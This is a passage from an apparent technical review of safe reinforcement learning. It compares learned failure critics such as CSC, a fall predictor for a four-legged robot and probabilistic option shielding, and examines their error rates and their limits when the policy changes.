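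In theory, the agent keeps drawing actions from its policy until one has an estimated risk below a limit, which gets stricter as the recent failure rate approaches the tolerated rate χ. If the critic heavily overestimated risk, this search might never end. In practice, the program therefore draws 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if that is above the limit. Only the ranking of the 100 actions then affects the choice, so raising every estimate by the same amount would not change it. Taking the lowest of 100 noisy estimates also favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates, which works against the deliberate overestimation. The inflated estimates also serve as a penalty when the policy learns.

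On five simulated tasks, including pushing a block without toppling it and walking without falling, CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods, with similar or better rewards. One comparison method, an ensemble of 20 critics adapted from *Leave no Trace*, also reached a failure rate near zero, but later in training. CSC's advantage is therefore early in training, when the circular problem is worst.

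Even with a tolerated failure rate of zero, CSC agents failed quite often at first, which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute to errors in the barely trained critic. The failure rate dropped below the chosen limits after about 500 episodes. In a car-navigation task, they also gave each method 1,000 examples labelled by whether the car was inside a trap. This reduced failures for every method, and CSC made particularly good use of the labels.

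It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from overestimating risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, but they did not report a run with α at zero, which would have isolated the effect of overestimation.

*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It penalizes large cost estimates during training and caps each estimate at the total cost allowed, so an exaggerated estimate doesn't stop the agent from exploring. The agent is allowed a limited number of violations, so a missed danger does less harm than it would to an agent that must never fail.

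### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

Ju and colleagues (2026) train a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for the next 25 steps, using simulated falls as examples of failure. They train five networks and average the most pessimistic 40% of the predictions. The method adjusts a risky action just enough to stop the predicted safety from dropping too fast, rather than rejecting the action, and adjusts it less when the networks disagree.

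In simulations with random pushes and disturbed actions, robots with this critic succeeded more often than robots with no safety filter or with one that checked only one step ahead. These tests measured how robust the finished policy was, not how many accidents happened during learning.

Ju and colleagues also tested the critic against SafeFall, a 2025 predictor that tells a humanoid robot when to switch to a protective way of falling. They call a missed danger a "false positive" and a false alarm a "false negative", so the table uses translated labels. Both predictors ran at 50 steps per second.

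| Ground | Predictor | Missed dangers | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | New critic | 8.0% | 7.4% | 30 steps (0.60 s) |
| Flat | SafeFall | 16.8% | 1.6% | 12 steps (0.24 s) |
| Uneven | New critic | 17.6% | 6.1% | 25 steps (0.50 s) |
| Uneven | SafeFall | 24.8% | 1.3% | 17 steps (0.34 s) |

The new critic missed fewer dangers than SafeFall and warned earlier, but it raised nearly five times as many false alarms. The two weren't compared at equal false-alarm rates, so some of the new critic's advantage may come from a more sensitive setting. SafeFall was also bound to warn late because it was trained to treat only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. The new critic trained on flat ground, and its rate of missed dangers more than doubled on uneven ground.

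Two details make the figures harder to interpret. The error rates cover only the last five steps of each run, so they exclude earlier false alarms. The average warning time of 30 steps is also longer than the critic's 25-step horizon, so some warnings must have come from states that would have been labeled safe during its training.

The paper also gives an accuracy of 62% for both predictors on flat ground, which doesn't fit the error rates. If the new critic misjudged 8.0% of unsafe runs and 7.4% of safe runs, its accuracy would be about 92%. If both error rates are shares of all runs, it would be about 85%. The 62% must measure something else, and the error rates are the more useful comparison.

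### Judging a whole manoeuvre

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, judge several steps at once. An *option* is a ready-made behaviour that lasts for several steps, such as driving to the next intersection on the left. Their critic estimates the probability that the agent will complete the whole option safely. Its target is

P(safe | s,a) · [ β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P̂(safe | s′,o) ]

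where β(s′) is the probability that option *o* ends in the next state, and P̂ is the critic's own estimate. Suppose a pedestrian stands three cells ahead. The steps have safety probabilities of 1, 1 and 0, so their product is 0 and the option is unsafe from the start. A filter that looks one step ahead would see no problem until the car was next to the pedestrian.

The program then multiplies the probability of choosing each option by that option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the agent is equally likely to go up or left, with safety estimates of 0.1 and 1, the chance of going up falls from 50% to 9%. The shield makes the agent less likely to choose dangerous options, but it only rules out options whose estimated safety is zero.

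Here people supply the knowledge of danger by writing rules that determine, from sensors for the four neighbouring cells, whether the next step is safe. Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules and sensors are perfect. The critic only has to learn how one-step dangers add up over an option, but it still learns this from steps the agent takes, either beforehand or while the policy is learning.

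They tested the method in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route during school hours. On the larger map, a critic trained alongside the policy cut violations by 83% compared with a standard method that penalizes violations and adjusts the penalty during training. With a pretrained critic, violations were close to zero, though this count appears to leave out any that occurred while collecting the pretraining data. On a smaller map, the car also had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its last move. There, the versions with the jointly trained and pretrained critics had 75% and 98% fewer violations, respectively, than a one-step shield, and all the methods learned an optimal or nearly optimal route.

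### Why fewer accidents do not prove that the critic is accurate

A critic can prevent accidents even if it can't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 50 of which would cause an accident. One critic blocks 40 of the dangerous actions and 50 of the safe ones. Another blocks 90% of all actions at random. On average, the random critic allows 5 accidents, compared with 10 for the first critic, but it also blocks 855 of the 950 safe actions. In the extreme case, the critic that classified every Hopper state as dangerous would prevent every fall by keeping the robot from moving at all.

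In the city simulation, an agent that received a fixed penalty for each violation never learned to reach the goal on the larger map at any of six penalty sizes, yet it had only about 140 violations in each case. The standard method with an adjustable penalty did reach the goal, with 773 violations in the tuning runs. An 83% reduction from that figure would leave about 130, so the number of violations would hardly distinguish the shielded agent, which solved the task, from an agent that learned nothing useful.

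The methods in this section do well on both reward and accidents, which rules out a critic that blocks everything. But an agent needs only one open route to its goal, so a critic could wrongly block many safe states without lowering the reward. That error would go unnoticed until the task changed and the agent needed those states.

Only one of these studies, by Ju and colleagues, reports how often the critic was wrong. Ascari and colleagues show coloured maps in which estimated safety is low on the way to the pedestrians and a forbidden military zone, but they give no error rates. They could have computed the exact probabilities for comparison, because even the larger map is a grid of only 43 by 43 cells.

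In Eysenbach and colleagues' grid world, the alarm cancelled actions mostly beside a square that the agent could enter but not leave. In another version, the agent had two equally rewarding goals, one of them inescapable, and the alarm cancelled actions far more often next to the inescapable one. These results suggest that the critic had located the danger, though they don't show how often it missed. The evidence for SQRL and CSC is limited to how often accidents happened and how much reward the agents earned.

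As a control, researchers could replace the critic with one that blocks the same share of actions at random and measure how much of the safety benefit remains. None of these studies reports such a test.

### When the policy changes after the critic has trained

A failure critic estimates the risk of taking an action and then following a particular policy, but that policy keeps changing during exploration. Suppose an early policy fell 40% of the time after stepping onto a bridge, while the current one falls 2% of the time. A critic trained on equal amounts of data from both would estimate the risk at 21%. A filter that blocks actions with an estimated risk above 10% would then stop the improved agent from crossing. If the policy has instead become riskier, for example by running faster, the old estimate is too low and the filter lets dangerous actions through.

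Srinivasan and colleagues address this by training the critic on a small store of recent runs made with the filter on. In their tests, the four-legged robot then fell less often during pretraining and earned more reward on the faster task, apparently because the critic was less pessimistic. But the critic rejected most safe actions early in training, so they departed from their theory in one respect and computed its targets as if the filter were off at the next step. The critic therefore estimates the risk of an unfiltered agent, which should usually be higher than the risk the filtered agent faces.

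CSC limits how much the policy can change in each update, so that the critic's data remain relevant. This also reduces the amount the critic adds to its risk estimates, which, like CQL's pessimism, shrinks as the policy and the data become more alike. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that the new policy's failure rate stays within the allowed limit if the critic overestimates risk by enough. With the settings in their experiments, their formula requires an average overestimate of about 28. But they cap the estimates at 1, so the guarantee does not cover those experiments, and the evidence for CSC is the measured failure rates.

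Option shielding avoids part of the problem. Once an option starts, it follows fixed instructions until it ends, so its chance of finishing safely doesn't depend on how the agent chooses between options. Ascari and colleagues can therefore train the critic on data from any policy for choosing options and keep using it as the agent's policy changes, provided the data cover the options and places the agent goes on to try. If the agent also learned the options themselves, the critic's estimates would go out of date whenever an option changed. Even with fixed options, the critic's estimates don't account for anything that happens after the option ends, so an option that leads safely to an intersection where every exit is dangerous has an estimated safety of 1.
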